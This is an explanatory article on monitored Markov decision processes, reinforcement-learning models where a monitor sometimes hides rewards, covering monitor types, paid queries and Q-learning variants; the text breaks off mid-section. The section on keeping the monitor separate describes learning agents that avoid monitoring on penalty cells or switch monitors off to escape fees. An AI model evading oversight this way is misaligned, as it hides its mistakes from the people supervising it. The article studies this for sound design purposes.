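# Monitored Markov decision processes: exploration when rewards are sometimes unobservable

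## What is a monitored Markov decision process?

A monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that earns a reward or penalty for every action but does not always observe it. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* as an extension of the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program or robot learns a task by trial and error from numerical feedback. The standard model assumes that the agent observes a reward after every action, but in practice it often doesn't, because a sensor breaks or the person giving feedback goes home. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a supervisor who leaves. The agent then sees no more rewards, but the task has not changed, because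 the supervisor, if present, would still give the same rewards for the same behaviour.

### The ordinary Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has five parts, ⟨S, A, R, P, γ⟩. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions open to the agent. At each time step t, the agent observes the state sₜ and takes an action aₜ. The reward function R then yields a number rₜ, which may be random, and the transition function P gives the probability of each possible next state sₜ₊₁. Both depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The agent starts without knowing R or P.

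The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, fixes how much later rewards count. The agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of the discounted sum

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

which the field calls the return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. With γ = 1 the second sum would be infinite, hence the restriction.

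A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. Its Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. An optimal policy has Q-values at least as high as those of any other policy for every state and action. An agent that knows these values can act optimally without further planning by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

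Q-learning is a standard method for estimating them without first working out P. The agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action, and after each step it corrects a single entry:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α [rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a)]

The bracketed term is a new estimate of the action's value, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this estimate. Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The bracketed term is then 4.6, and the entry moves halfway there, to 3.3. The agent cannot do this calculation without rₜ, and in a Mon-MDP it may not observe rₜ.

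The agent must also choose actions while the table is still wrong. An agent that always picks the action with the highest current estimate (a "greedy" agent) can settle on the first tolerable option and never try a better one. *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) describes ε-greedy action selection as the simplest remedy. The agent acts at random with probability ε and greedily otherwise. Random actions gather information (exploration), and greedy actions use it (exploitation). In an ordinary MDP, Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration converges to an optimal policy, provided that α and ε follow suitable schedules and the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. These visits are enough only because the agent observes the reward each time.

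### Adding the monitor

Parisi and colleagues use a household robot as their running example. It learns its chores from the owner's feedback and from smart sensors, but the owner is sometimes out, and the sensors may fail or not cover the whole home. The robot receives a penalty if it spills water while the owner is there but receives nothing if the owner is out, even though the spill is just as undesirable.

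A Mon-MDP represents this situation with two processes that run side by side. The environment is the task itself. The monitor is a second process, with its own states, actions, transitions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the reward that the environment generates. The full tuple is

⟨Sᵉ, Aᵉ, Pᵉ, Rᵉ, M, Sᵐ, Aᵐ, Pᵐ, Rᵐ, γ⟩

where the superscripts e and m mark what belongs to the environment and what to the monitor. For the robot, one could fill in the parts like this:

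| Symbol | Part | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sᵉ | environment states | where the robot is, what it carries, whether the floor is wet |
| Aᵉ | environment actions | move, pick up, pour |
| Pᵉ | environment transitions | a tipped bucket leaves a wet floor |
| Rᵉ | environment reward function | a penalty for a spill, a reward for clean dishes |
| Sᵐ | monitor states | owner home or out |
| Aᵐ | monitor actions | phone the owner, or do nothing |
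| Pᵐ | monitor transitions | the owner comes and goes, and a call may hasten the return |
| Rᵐ | monitor reward function | a small cost for each call |
| M | monitor function | shows the environment reward if the owner is home |
| γ | discount factor | one value for both kinds of reward |

At every step the agent observes the joint state s = (sᵉ, sᵐ) of the environment and the monitor, and chooses a joint action a = (aᵉ, aᵐ). In some Mon-MDPs the agent has no monitor action to choose and influences the monitor only through its environment actions, such as pressing a button.

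The monitor function M is the one part with no counterpart in an ordinary MDP. It takes the environment reward, the monitor state and the monitor action, and returns what the agent sees in place of the environment reward:

r̂ᵉₜ ~ M(rᵉₜ, sᵐₜ, aᵐₜ)

This output is the proxy reward, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "not observed". The agent learns something about its action from a reward of 0, but nothing from ⊥. As defined, M could also return a false number, for example by clipping large penalties. Kazemipour and colleagues exclude this by assuming a truthful monitor, which returns either the true environment reward or ⊥. The agent always observes the monitor reward rᵐₜ. This reward is often negative, because monitoring uses up somebody's time or a device's battery, but the definition does not require it to be.

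The environment's next state depends only on the current environment state and action, Pᵉ(sᵉₜ₊₁ | sᵉₜ, aᵉₜ). The monitor's next state depends on these as well as the current monitor state and action, Pᵐ(sᵐₜ₊₁ | sᵐₜ, aᵐₜ, sᵉₜ, aᵉₜ). So the robot can change the monitor state by acting in the house, for example by rolling into a sensor's range. Parisi and colleagues note that the robot can get a reward from that sensor only if the sensor is active and the robot is near enough.

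M does not take the environment state as an input, so the robot's distance from the sensor can affect the proxy reward only if the monitor state includes it. This causes a small problem, but only when the robot's movement is random, for example because its wheels sometimes slip. The joint transition probability is the product of Pᵐ and Pᵉ, so the next monitor state and the next environment state are drawn independently, given the current joint state and action. A monitor state meant to track the robot's distance therefore cannot reflect a slip on the step where it happens.

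The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ)

The agent has to maximise a sum that includes the true environment reward rᵉₜ, even though it observes only r̂ᵉₜ in its place. It always sees the monitor reward, which is the other part of the sum, but sees the environment reward only some of the time.

In one step of the household example, with invented numbers, the robot is in the kitchen with a full bucket, the floor is dry and the owner is out. The robot turns sharply and makes no phone call. Water spills on the floor, and the environment generates a reward of −10. The monitor function receives −10, "owner out" and "no call", and returns ⊥. The monitor reward is 0, because only a call makes it negative. Both processes then move to their next states, in which the floor is wet and the owner is still out. The robot observes this new joint state and the pair (⊥, 0),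 while its return falls by 10, discounted. If the owner had been home, the robot would have observed (−10, 0) and its return would have fallen by the same amount.

In both versions the robot can see that the floor is wet, but when the owner is out it gets no indication that a wet floor is bad. A Mon-MDP therefore differs from the better-known partially observable MDP, in which the agent gets only incomplete information about the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents the ordinary MDP as the simplified case of a partially observable MDP in which the observation reveals the state. The ordinary MDP is also a special case of the Mon-MDP. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, explain that a Mon-MDP reduces to an ordinary MDP when there is a single monitor state and a single monitor action, the monitor reward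 is 0, and the proxy reward always equals the environment reward. Parisi and colleagues also mention a model that combines partially observable MDPs and Mon-MDPs, in which the agent can fully observe neither the states nor the rewards.

### Why keep the monitor apart from the task?

The second process adds complexity, with five components of its own, and the main argument for it is that the robot gains nothing by hiding a mistake. The environment reward function takes only sᵉ and aᵉ as inputs. If the robot unplugs a camera or waits until the owner has left, the monitor state changes, and with it what the robot will observe, but the penalty for a spill stays the same.

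This holds by construction for the objective, but not necessarily for every learning method. An agent that treats ⊥ as a reward of 0 will come to rate an unmonitored spill as harmless. Parisi and colleagues found this behaviour in a small grid task, where such an agent learned not to ask for monitoring on penalty cells and then walked over them. The argument also doesn't cover monitor rewards. These count towards the return, so if they are negative at every step while monitoring is on, the agent gains by switching it off. In another of their test tasks, the monitor reward is −0.2 for each step with monitoring on, and the optimal policy includes switching it off on the way to the goal. A designer who wants the sensors left alone must write that into one of the reward functions.

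Separating the monitor from the task also has practical uses. The designer can tell the agent how the monitor works and leave it only the task to learn. Kazemipour and colleagues report that their algorithm learns faster with that knowledge. An agent that models the monitor can try unfamiliar actions when it expects to see their rewards and act cautiously otherwise. The robot might experiment while the owner is home and keep to familiar routines when the owner is out. What the agent has learned about either process can also remain useful when the other changes. If the robot gets new chores in the same house, it can still use what it learned about when the owner tends to be home and which rooms have sensors. What it learned about spills being bad still applies if it moves to a similar house without monitoring. Parisi and colleagues argue for this kind of transfer but do not test it, and they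 list training with a monitor and then deploying without one as future work.

They also consider two simpler ways to model the household and reject both. The first treats it as an ordinary MDP with a delayed reward, where the agent is penalized for a spill only when the owner returns and finds the floor wet. They object that the reward would then depend on the past, which violates the Markov property unless the state records long sequences of actions. They also object that the agent would have to work out which of its many earlier actions caused the penalty.

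The objection seems overstated for the spill. Whether the floor is wet is an obvious thing to include in the state anyway, and a penalty for "floor wet and owner present" doesn't depend on earlier events. The objection is stronger when the damage leaves no simple trace.

The paper's other objection to the delayed-reward model is stronger. If the water dries before the owner comes back, or the robot spills only where the owner will not look, the delayed penalty never arrives. Such a spill carries no penalty in the delayed-reward model, so an optimal policy may include it. More memory or a better learning algorithm cannot fix this, because the model specifies a different task. The delayed reward is correct if the owner cares only about finding a dry floor in the evening, but the Mon-MDP is meant for an owner who minds the spill itself, whether or not anyone sees it.

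The second alternative keeps all the information but merges the environment and monitor states into one variable, and their actions into another. Parisi and colleagues reply that an agent would then need a "carefully constructed generalization bias" in how it represents states to recognise that a spill is bad when the owner is away. For example, the grid task with the costly monitor has nine cells and four moves, so it has 36 environment state-action pairs. Because the monitor is either on or off, merging produces 72 pairs, and the agent never sees the environment reward for the 36 with the monitor off. An agent that treats those pairs as unrelated to the others can't learn their rewards. If it knows that the environment reward does not depend on the monitor, it needs only 36 reward estimates, because a reward observed with the monitor on also applies when it is off.

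The problem can be stated after merging, because the joint process is an ordinary MDP. The Q-function still needs all 72 entries, since whether the monitor is on affects later outcomes. Merging discards one piece of knowledge, that certain pairs share a reward, and a designer who wants it back has to rebuild the separation by hand.

That assumption can be false. Noisy vacuuming may be welcome while the owner is out and a nuisance while the owner is home. The owner's presence then affects the task, so it has to be part of the environment state, and "vacuuming, owner home" and "vacuuming, owner out" become different state-action pairs with different rewards. If the owner is the only source of feedback, the robot can never observe the reward for vacuuming while the owner is out. For chores like not spilling water, feedback given while the owner is home still applies when the owner is out, because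 the quality of the work doesn't depend on who is in the house.

### An optimal policy always exists

Every Mon-MDP has at least one optimal policy, however little the monitor shows. The joint reward rₜ = rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ is defined at every step, even when the agent does not see all of it. Together with the joint states, joint actions and joint transition function, it forms an ordinary MDP. An optimal policy therefore exists under the standard assumptions that the reward and transition functions do not change over time, rewards are bounded, and γ is below 1. As Parisi and colleagues point out, this reasoning does not depend on the monitor function M, so two Mon-MDPs that differ only in M have the same optimal policies, even if one monitor shows every reward and the other always returns ⊥.

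With the second monitor, though, an agent could find such a policy only by luck. Even a single hidden reward can cause this problem. Kazemipour and colleagues explain that an agent that can never discover that an action yields the highest reward cannot learn to seek it, and that one that can never discover that an action yields the lowest reward cannot learn to avoid it. Whether learning is possible depends on which rewards the monitor eventually reveals.

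The optimal policy also doesn't show how an agent should learn. In the simplest of the grid tasks in Parisi and colleagues, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and each request for monitoring gives a reward of -0.2. The optimal policy walks to the goal and never requests monitoring, since a request lowers the total reward without affecting the task. But an agent that has never requested monitoring has never seen the reward of 1, so it can reach the goal a thousand times and have no evidence that the goal is worth anything. In an ordinary MDP, it would have seen that reward the first time it reached the goal.

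## What kinds of monitor are there, and where does a paid query fit?

In the grid task where a request for monitoring carries a penalty of 0.2, the agent needs a single action to see a reward, and the request always works. Other kinds of monitoring take more effort, since a robot may have to walk to a switch first, or call the one person who is home, and it may still get no answer. Kazemipour and colleagues test their algorithm with eight monitors that cover such cases. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) had already used six of them, some in slightly different forms.

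### The eight monitors

The table lists the versions in Kazemipour and colleagues' paper. Here ρ is the probability that the monitor shows the reward once the agent has met the monitor's conditions.

| Monitor | Monitor states | Monitor actions | Monitor reward | When it shows the environment reward | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | one | one | 0 | always | nothing |
| Semi-Random | one | one | 0 | always if the reward is 0, otherwise half the time | try again |
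| Full-Random | one | one | 0 | with probability ρ | try again |
| Ask | one | ask, or do nothing | −0.2 per request | with probability ρ after a request | take one paid action |
| Button | on, off | one | −0.2 per step while on | with probability ρ while on | travel to a button |
| N-Supporters | which of N people is present, redrawn at random each step | call one of the N | −0.2 for calling the person present, +0.001 otherwise | with probability ρ after calling the person present | call the right person and forgo a small bonus |
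| N-Experts | as for N-Supporters | call one of the N, or do nothing | −0.2 for the person present, −0.001 for anyone else, 0 for doing nothing | as for N-Supporters | call the right person |
| Level-Up | N levels | N numbered actions, or do nothing | −0.2 for any numbered action | with probability ρ at the top level | take a correct sequence of paid actions |

Under Full-Random, the agent can only repeat an action until its reward appears, which takes 1/ρ attempts on average. Semi-Random hides rewards according to their value, which can bias what the agent learns. One of the test tasks is River Swim, a chain of six states in which the agent swims against a current. As Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling describe it, swimming right from the last state earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise earns 0, so the true average reward is 0.6. Semi-Random shows every 0 but only half of the 1s. Although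 the rewards it shows are accurate, their average tends towards 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, so the agent's estimate is too low. Full-Random avoids this bias because it hides all rewards equally often.

Kazemipour and colleagues also mark some cells whose rewards stay hidden under every monitor except Full. For these cells, the monitor state must also include the agent's position, which the table leaves out.

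### Ask, the paid query

Ask is the simplest monitor that gives the agent a choice:

Sᵐ = {ON}, Aᵐ = {ASK, NO-OP}

rᵐₜ = −0.2 if aᵐₜ = ASK, and 0 otherwise

r̂ᵉₜ = rᵉₜ with probability ρ if aᵐₜ = ASK, and ⊥ in all other cases

The monitor state never changes, so a request affects only the current step. Each request carries a penalty of 0.2, whether or not the agent gets an answer, so the agent loses 0.2/ρ on average for each reward it observes. If ρ is 0.05, the lowest value that Kazemipour and colleagues test, the agent makes 20 requests on average and loses 4, while reaching the goal in most of their tasks earns only 1.

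N-Experts becomes Ask when N = 1. The monitor then has one state, 0, and two actions, 0 and 1. Action 0 calls the only expert, who is always present, so it always incurs a penalty of 0.2 and shows the reward with probability ρ. Action 1 does nothing and incurs no penalty. The penalty of 0.001 for calling the wrong expert can't arise. This equivalence relies on the formula for N-Experts, which applies the 0.2 penalty to every call to the right expert. The accompanying description instead applies it "upon observing the environment reward". Unanswered calls would then incur no penalty, and N-Experts with N = 1 would differ from Ask whenever ρ is below 1.

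N-Supporters has no action for doing nothing, so it does not reduce to Ask, even with N = 1. The agent would then call the only supporter at every step and receive a penalty of 0.2 each time.

### Monitors that need more than one request

With the Button monitor, the agent turns monitoring on and off by bumping into a button somewhere in the grid. The agent is penalized at each step while the monitor is on, so the total penalty for seeing a reward depends on its distance from the button. If the button is ten steps from the cell whose reward the agent wants to see, the penalties on the way there add up to about 2. The monitor starts on or off at random, so an agent that already knows the task may still have to visit the button to stop the penalties. In the earlier version, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling applied a penalty of 2 if the monitor was still on when the episode ended, which gave the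 agent a stronger reason to switch it off.

In N-Supporters and N-Experts, the agent observes the monitor state, which is the identity of the person present, so it doesn't have to guess who is there. It must learn which action calls which person, using a much larger table of joint state-action pairs than with Ask. A grid with 36 environment state-action pairs has 72 joint pairs with Ask and 720 with four experts, because four experts mean four monitor states and five monitor actions.

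N-Supporters adds a distraction by giving the agent a reward of 0.001 each time it calls someone who isn't there. The optimal policy is therefore to walk to the goal while calling the wrong person all the way. An agent that starts doing this too early never observes an environment reward, so it never learns where the goal is.

Level-Up requires a sequence. The monitor has levels 0 to N − 1, and at each level one numbered action is correct. According to the description, a correct action raises the level by one, a wrong one resets it to 0, and doing nothing leaves it unchanged. The printed formula for a correct action is

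sᵐₜ₊₁ = max(sᵐₜ + 1, N − 1)

which doesn't match. With four levels, a correct action at level 0 would lead to max(1, 3) = 3, straight to the top. A correct action at level 3 would lead to max(4, 3) = 4, a level that does not exist. Replacing "max" with "min" gives 1 and 3, as the description requires. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling print the same "max", but in their own example a correct action at level 1 leads to level 2. The "max" is almost certainly a misprint.

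Implementing the printed formula would produce a much easier monitor. An agent that picks numbered actions at random has a 1 in 4 chance of getting one right, but only a 1 in 64 chance of getting three right in a row. Until it reaches the top, it sees only fees and ⊥, so it has no evidence that seeing rewards is possible at all. Once it knows the sequence, Level-Up is fairly cheap, because the climb costs 0.6 and the agent can then stay at the top for free until the episode ends. Ask costs more than that in total from the fourth request onwards.

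### The paid query as active reinforcement learning

The paid query is older than the Mon-MDP. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) motivates it with a medical trial of two treatments. The treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 for each additional patient. After 200 trials the difference between the treatments is tiny, and someone has to decide whether another evaluation is worth the money. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), which began as a workshop paper in 2016, calls this problem active reinforcement learning. At each step the agent chooses an action and whether to pay a fixed, known cost c to observe the reward.

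Schulze and Evans write the query as iₜ, which is 1 if the agent pays and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's return is

Σₜ (R(sₜ, aₜ) − c·iₜ)

and it includes the rewards that the agent did not observe. Ask with a fee of c and ρ = 1 gives the same sum. The environment reward is R(sₜ, aₜ), the monitor reward is −c·iₜ, and an unpaid step returns ⊥, the symbol that Schulze and Evans also use. One difference is that they add up rewards over a fixed number of steps without discounting, while a Mon-MDP normally needs γ below 1. This is easy to fix, since Parisi and colleagues allow γ = 1 in tasks that are sure to end.

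Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling describe Mon-MDPs as a framework that encompasses active reinforcement learning. That is correct as a description of how the agent, the task and the penalties for asking interact, but the two literatures define optimal behavior differently. The optimal policy of a Mon-MDP is the best policy for an agent that already knows the rewards, so with Ask it never asks. In active reinforcement learning, an optimal agent starts with only a prior probability distribution over possible rewards, and asks whenever the expected benefit of the answer exceeds c. The main problem in active reinforcement learning is to work out when that is.

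The experiments reflect this difference. Kazemipour and colleagues pause learning every 100 steps and measure the greedy policy's return. This score excludes fees paid during training, so an agent that asked 10,000 times can score as well as one that asked 50 times. For the medical trial, such a score would leave out the main expense.

### What a fixed price leaves out

A query with a fixed price and a guaranteed answer can't represent a supervisor who leaves or a sensor that works only in some rooms. It also can't represent a switch that the agent has to reach first, because a query in active reinforcement learning has no effect on later queries. Krueger and colleagues recognised part of this limitation, pointing out that keeping a person on call is itself costly and suggesting a price that depends on the situation. A Mon-MDP can express such a price through the monitor state, for example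 by charging more at night.

The Mon-MDP still makes two of their simplifying assumptions: the agent sees a reward immediately or not at all, and it can only ask about what it is doing now. For example, the household robot can't ask in the evening how well it washed the dishes at noon. The monitor function receives only the current reward, and the monitor's transitions don't depend on the reward, so a monitor can't store a random reward and reveal it later.

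### What the special case gains

When the price of a query is fixed, Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy in a bandit is to query for some number of rounds and then never again. A bandit is a task with no changing state, where the agent chooses among the same K actions ("arms") in every round. If the agent skips a query, it knows no more in the next round but has fewer rounds left in which to use an answer, so a query that wasn't worth its price before isn't worth it now.

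This argument still holds if some queries go unanswered at random, because after a failed query the agent also knows no more than before and has less time left. It fails if the price or the chance of an answer changes. For example, an agent may sensibly stop asking when the owner goes out and start again when the owner returns.

The worst-case regret is also known for bandits with paid queries. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm, and here it includes the query fees. To tell apart two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, the agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, the agent loses at most Δ per observation, for a total of about 1/Δ. With paid queries, it pays c per observation however close the arms are, for a total of about c/Δ². If the agent doesn't try to tell the arms apart, it can lose up to Δ in each of n rounds.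 Regret is highest when Δ makes these two losses equal. Ignoring constants, the worst-case regret is then n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit and n^(2/3) with paid queries, or 1,000 and 10,000 over a million rounds.

In tasks with states, the value of a query also depends on whether the answer could change a decision. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small tasks in which the agent has a choice at only one state. In Late Fork the choice comes at the end. The agent has to pass through all the earlier states anyway, so it should query only at the fork. In Early Fork the choice comes at the start, and every later reward helps to determine which branch is better, so the agent should query everywhere. Krueger and colleagues turn this idea into a rule for the number of times to query a state-action pair:

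N(s, a) = k · E · VOI / c

E is the number of episodes left, and VOI, the value of information, is the expected gain per episode from knowing that reward exactly. The constant k sets how readily the agent queries. With k = 1, 100 episodes left, a gain of 0.05 per episode and a cost of 0.2, the agent queries the pair 25 times. If the pair is unavoidable and its reward can't affect any choice, VOI is 0 and the agent never queries it. The rule is a heuristic and ignores, for example, the cost of reaching a state, which is the main cost with the Button monitor.

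Active reinforcement learning can in principle be solved exactly. Schulze and Evans convert it into an ordinary planning problem by adding the agent's beliefs about rewards and transitions to the state. The agent updates its beliefs about rewards when it sees a number and leaves them unchanged when it sees ⊥. Their planner simulates possible futures and approaches the best possible behaviour as the number of simulations grows. The same conversion should work for a Mon-MDP, but the agent would also need beliefs about the monitor, whereas in active reinforcement learning it already knows how queries work. Even active reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation to solve this way. For K arms with rewards of 0 or 1, played over n rounds, Krueger and colleagues count on the order of n^(2K) belief states, which is already 10⁸ for two arms and 100 rounds.

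### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring is a framework for bandits in which the agent may not see the payoff of its action. Krueger and colleagues show that a K-armed bandit with paid queries is a special case with 2K actions, one for each arm with a query and one for each arm without. According to Kazemipour and colleagues, partial monitoring also inspired the Mon-MDP. The main difference is that a bandit has no states, so an action can determine what the agent sees now but can't move it to a state where it will see more later.

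Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling say that Mon-MDPs also encompass partial monitoring. This claim is too broad, because a Mon-MDP has fixed reward and transition functions. Krueger and colleagues note that most work on partial monitoring assumes an adversarial environment, where an opponent may choose the outcomes. The claim is more plausible for partial monitoring with outcomes drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

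### Hidden states

Some work on partially observable MDPs also attaches a cost to seeing the state. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that pays to observe the next state and maximises its rewards minus the observation costs. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (Ryabchenko and Mou, 2025) gives each action its own probability β(a) of revealing the resulting state. This resembles the ρ of the Ask monitor, except that after a failed observation the agent no longer knows its current state and has to act on the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since.

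Rewards also work differently. In Ryabchenko and Mou's model, whenever the agent observes the state, it also learns the total reward since the previous observation, so that total includes every reward it had not yet seen. In a Mon-MDP, a reward that the monitor hides is not revealed later.

Knowledge of a state also goes out of date, unlike knowledge of a fixed reward function. A robot that makes a paid query to locate the bucket may need to make another after someone moves it, but once it knows that spills are bad, it has no reason to ask again. So even an agent that knows the task perfectly may keep paying for observations when states are hidden, whereas if only rewards are hidden, observing them is useful only for learning.

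### Sparse rewards and human feedback

Sparse rewards are different from hidden ones. In a sparse-reward task, nearly every action earns 0, and the agent may take a long time to find any other reward. But it still learns something from each 0, whereas ⊥ gives it no information about the reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling point out that a Mon-MDP can also give the agent an informative, visible reward at almost every step and still hide the few rewards that determine the best policy.

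Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. Krueger and colleagues describe a 2014 system by Daniel and others in which people rate how well a robot grasps objects. Schulze and Evans add that the system selects which attempts people should rate, so some attempts go unrated. This system is an exception to the distinction Kazemipour and colleagues draw between learning from human feedback and Mon-MDPs. They say that the reward in learning from human feedback is either always or never observable, depending on whether the human provides guidance.

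A clearer difference is what the person judges. In Daniel's system, the person rates a whole attempt. In TAMER, an earlier framework that Krueger and colleagues also discuss, a teacher's signal usually expresses how good an action is, including its later consequences. A monitor reports the reward for one step, so a Mon-MDP can model an owner who comments on each thing the robot does and sometimes leaves the room. It has no direct way to model an owner who watches the robot clean the whole kitchen and then gives it a score.

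## How should an agent learn from a step whose reward it did not see?

When the monitor returns ⊥, the Q-learning update lacks the reward it needs. The simplest fix is to treat ⊥ as 0, and Parisi and colleagues show what can go wrong with this using a task with three states, A, B and C. The agent can go back and forth between A and B or between B and C. A round trip between A and B gives one reward of 2 and one of −10, for a total of −8. A round trip between B and C gives one reward of 1 and one of −1, for a total of 0. The agent can ask for monitoring at every step, and asking does not reduce its reward.

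If γ is high enough, the best policy is to go back and forth between B and C. But an agent that treats ⊥ as 0 can ask for monitoring on the move that earns 2 and not on the move that earns −10. With this selective monitoring, the round trip between A and B appears to earn 2, while the one between B and C appears to earn only 1. So the agent goes back and forth between A and B and loses 8 per round trip. It may well have seen the −10 while exploring, but its table has separate entries for moving with and without monitoring, and the −10 only affected the entry for moving with monitoring.

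### Three small grids

Parisi and colleagues compare five versions of Q-learning that differ in how they handle ⊥. They test each one on three 3×3 grids. The agent starts in the top-left cell and earns 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends after 50 steps.

- **Simple** has no other environment rewards. The agent can request monitoring for a fee of 0.2.
- **Penalty** has the same monitor, but some cells give −10.
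- **Button** keeps the penalty cells and uses the Button monitor. The button is on the bottom wall of the bottom-right cell, and the agent presses it by moving down.

Each of the 100 runs trains for 10,000 steps with γ = 0.99 and a different random seed. Each version learned the same policy in every run, so the choice of seed does not explain its failures.

### Replacing ⊥ with a constant

The first version uses the ordinary update with 0 in place of ⊥. On a step with a hidden reward, the bracketed term becomes

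0 + rᵐₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a)

In the Simple grid, the agent learns to ask for monitoring as it enters the goal. Asking there gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, while not asking appears to give 0 but really gives 1. In the other two grids, the agent doesn't avoid the penalty cells, and in the Button grid it presses the button before walking to the goal.

No other constant works either, even in the Simple grid. If the constant is below 0.8, asking at the goal still looks better than not asking. If it is 0.8 or more, every unmonitored step appears to earn at least 0.8, so wandering looks better than entering the goal and ending the episode. Parisi and colleagues tried −10 and 1 as well as 0. With −10, the agent always sought monitoring, and with 1, it never sought monitoring or went to the goal. In the Button grid, the agent trained with 1 avoided the penalty cells on its way to switch monitoring off, but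 stopped avoiding them once it was off.

### Skipping the update

The second version leaves the Q-table unchanged whenever the agent sees ⊥. The agent therefore learns only from complete data, and the entries for unmonitored actions never change from their starting values. All entries start at −10 in the main experiments, so monitored actions soon look better. In the Simple and Penalty grids, the agent asks for monitoring in every state. In the Button grid, it walks to the goal without switching monitoring off if monitoring is on, and moves at random if monitoring is off.

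The starting values therefore determine what the agent does. When Parisi and colleagues started all entries at 1, the agent never asked for monitoring and acted at random, because the unmonitored entries stayed at 1 and the monitored ones could not learn a value above 1.

Skipping the update also wastes information. The agent still observes the monitor reward and the next state on an unmonitored step, and it could learn from both.

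### Two Q-functions

The third and fourth versions make use of the monitor reward by keeping two tables. Qᵉ estimates the return from environment rewards, and Qᵐ the return from monitor rewards. In the third version, the new estimates are

for Qᵉ(sᵉₜ, aᵉₜ): r̂ᵉₜ + γ max Qᵉ(sᵉₜ₊₁, aᵉ), only if r̂ᵉₜ ≠ ⊥

for Qᵐ(sᵉₜ, aᵉₜ, sᵐₜ, aᵐₜ): rᵐₜ + γ max Qᵐ(sᵉₜ₊₁, aᵉ, sᵐₜ₊₁, aᵐ), at every step

Qᵐ includes the environment state and action because the agent can change the monitor state by moving. Qᵉ leaves out the monitor, so a −10 reward the agent saw with monitoring on also counts when monitoring is off.

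With two tables, the agent needs a rule for combining them. The third version ("Joint") chooses the pair of environment and monitor actions with the highest sum Qᵉ + Qᵐ. This gives an optimal policy in the Simple and Penalty grids. In the Button grid, the policy is wrong in only one joint state, the top-left cell with monitoring on, where the agent walks into the wall. But half of all episodes start in that state, because monitoring is initially on or off at random. In those episodes, the agent stays in the corner for all 50 steps and gets a discounted return of about −7.9.

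To see how this can happen, suppose the goal is two moves to the right of the start, with a penalty cell in between, and the safe route starts downwards and takes six moves. These distances are illustrative, but they produce the behaviour that Parisi and colleagues report.

| First move | Qᵉ | Qᵐ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| down, along the safe route | 0.95 | −0.79 | 0.16 |
| right, over the penalty cell | −9.01 | −0.40 | −9.41 |
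| up or left, into the wall | 0.94 | −0.59 | 0.35 |

Qᵉ is highest for moving down. Qᵐ is highest for moving right, because that is the quickest way to end the episode and stop the fees, and Qᵐ doesn't include the −10. Walking into the wall is second best in both columns but has the highest sum.

The sum is misleading because the values in the two tables are based on different behaviour after the first move. The 0.94 is correct only if the agent takes the safe route after bumping into the wall, and the −0.59 only if it crosses the penalty cell. It can't do both, so no policy achieves a return of 0.35. After the bump, the agent is back in the same joint state and makes the same choice again.

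Parisi and colleagues also construct a smaller example, in which an agent in state B can stay there or end the episode with a positive reward by moving to A or C. Suppose A gives an environment reward of 1 and C gives a monitor reward of 1. Qᵉ + Qᵐ is then 1 for moving to either state. For staying, it is 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98, because Qᵉ is computed as if the agent will go to A next and Qᵐ as if it will go to C. So the agent stays in B forever and earns nothing.

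The fourth version ("Sequential") removes this conflict. The agent first picks the environment action with the highest Qᵉ, then the monitor action with the highest Qᵐ given that environment action. The update for Qᵐ uses the same rule for the next step, so both tables now assume the same behaviour. The agent again learns an optimal policy in the Simple and Penalty grids. In the Button grid, it goes to the goal but never switches monitoring off. Pressing the button would delay the goal by one step, which would reduce the return by about 0.01, but it would also end the monitoring fee of 0.2 per step. The agent doesn't press it because it chooses environment actions using Qᵉ alone, which leaves out the fee.

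Sequential does converge to an optimal policy in every Mon-MDP that Parisi and colleagues call invariant, meaning that some optimal policy is also optimal for the environment alone. This guarantee holds under the same conditions as their main convergence result. The Button grid isn't invariant, because an agent maximizing only environment rewards would never stop to press the button.

### A reward model

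The fifth version goes back to a single Q-function and adds a reward model, R̂(sᵉ, aᵉ), which stores the average of all the rewards the agent has seen for each environment state and action. N counts these observations. When the agent sees a reward, it updates both:

N(sᵉₜ, aᵉₜ) ← N(sᵉₜ, aᵉₜ) + 1

R̂(sᵉₜ, aᵉₜ) ← [(N(sᵉₜ, aᵉₜ) − 1) R̂(sᵉₜ, aᵉₜ) + r̂ᵉₜ] / N(sᵉₜ, aᵉₜ)

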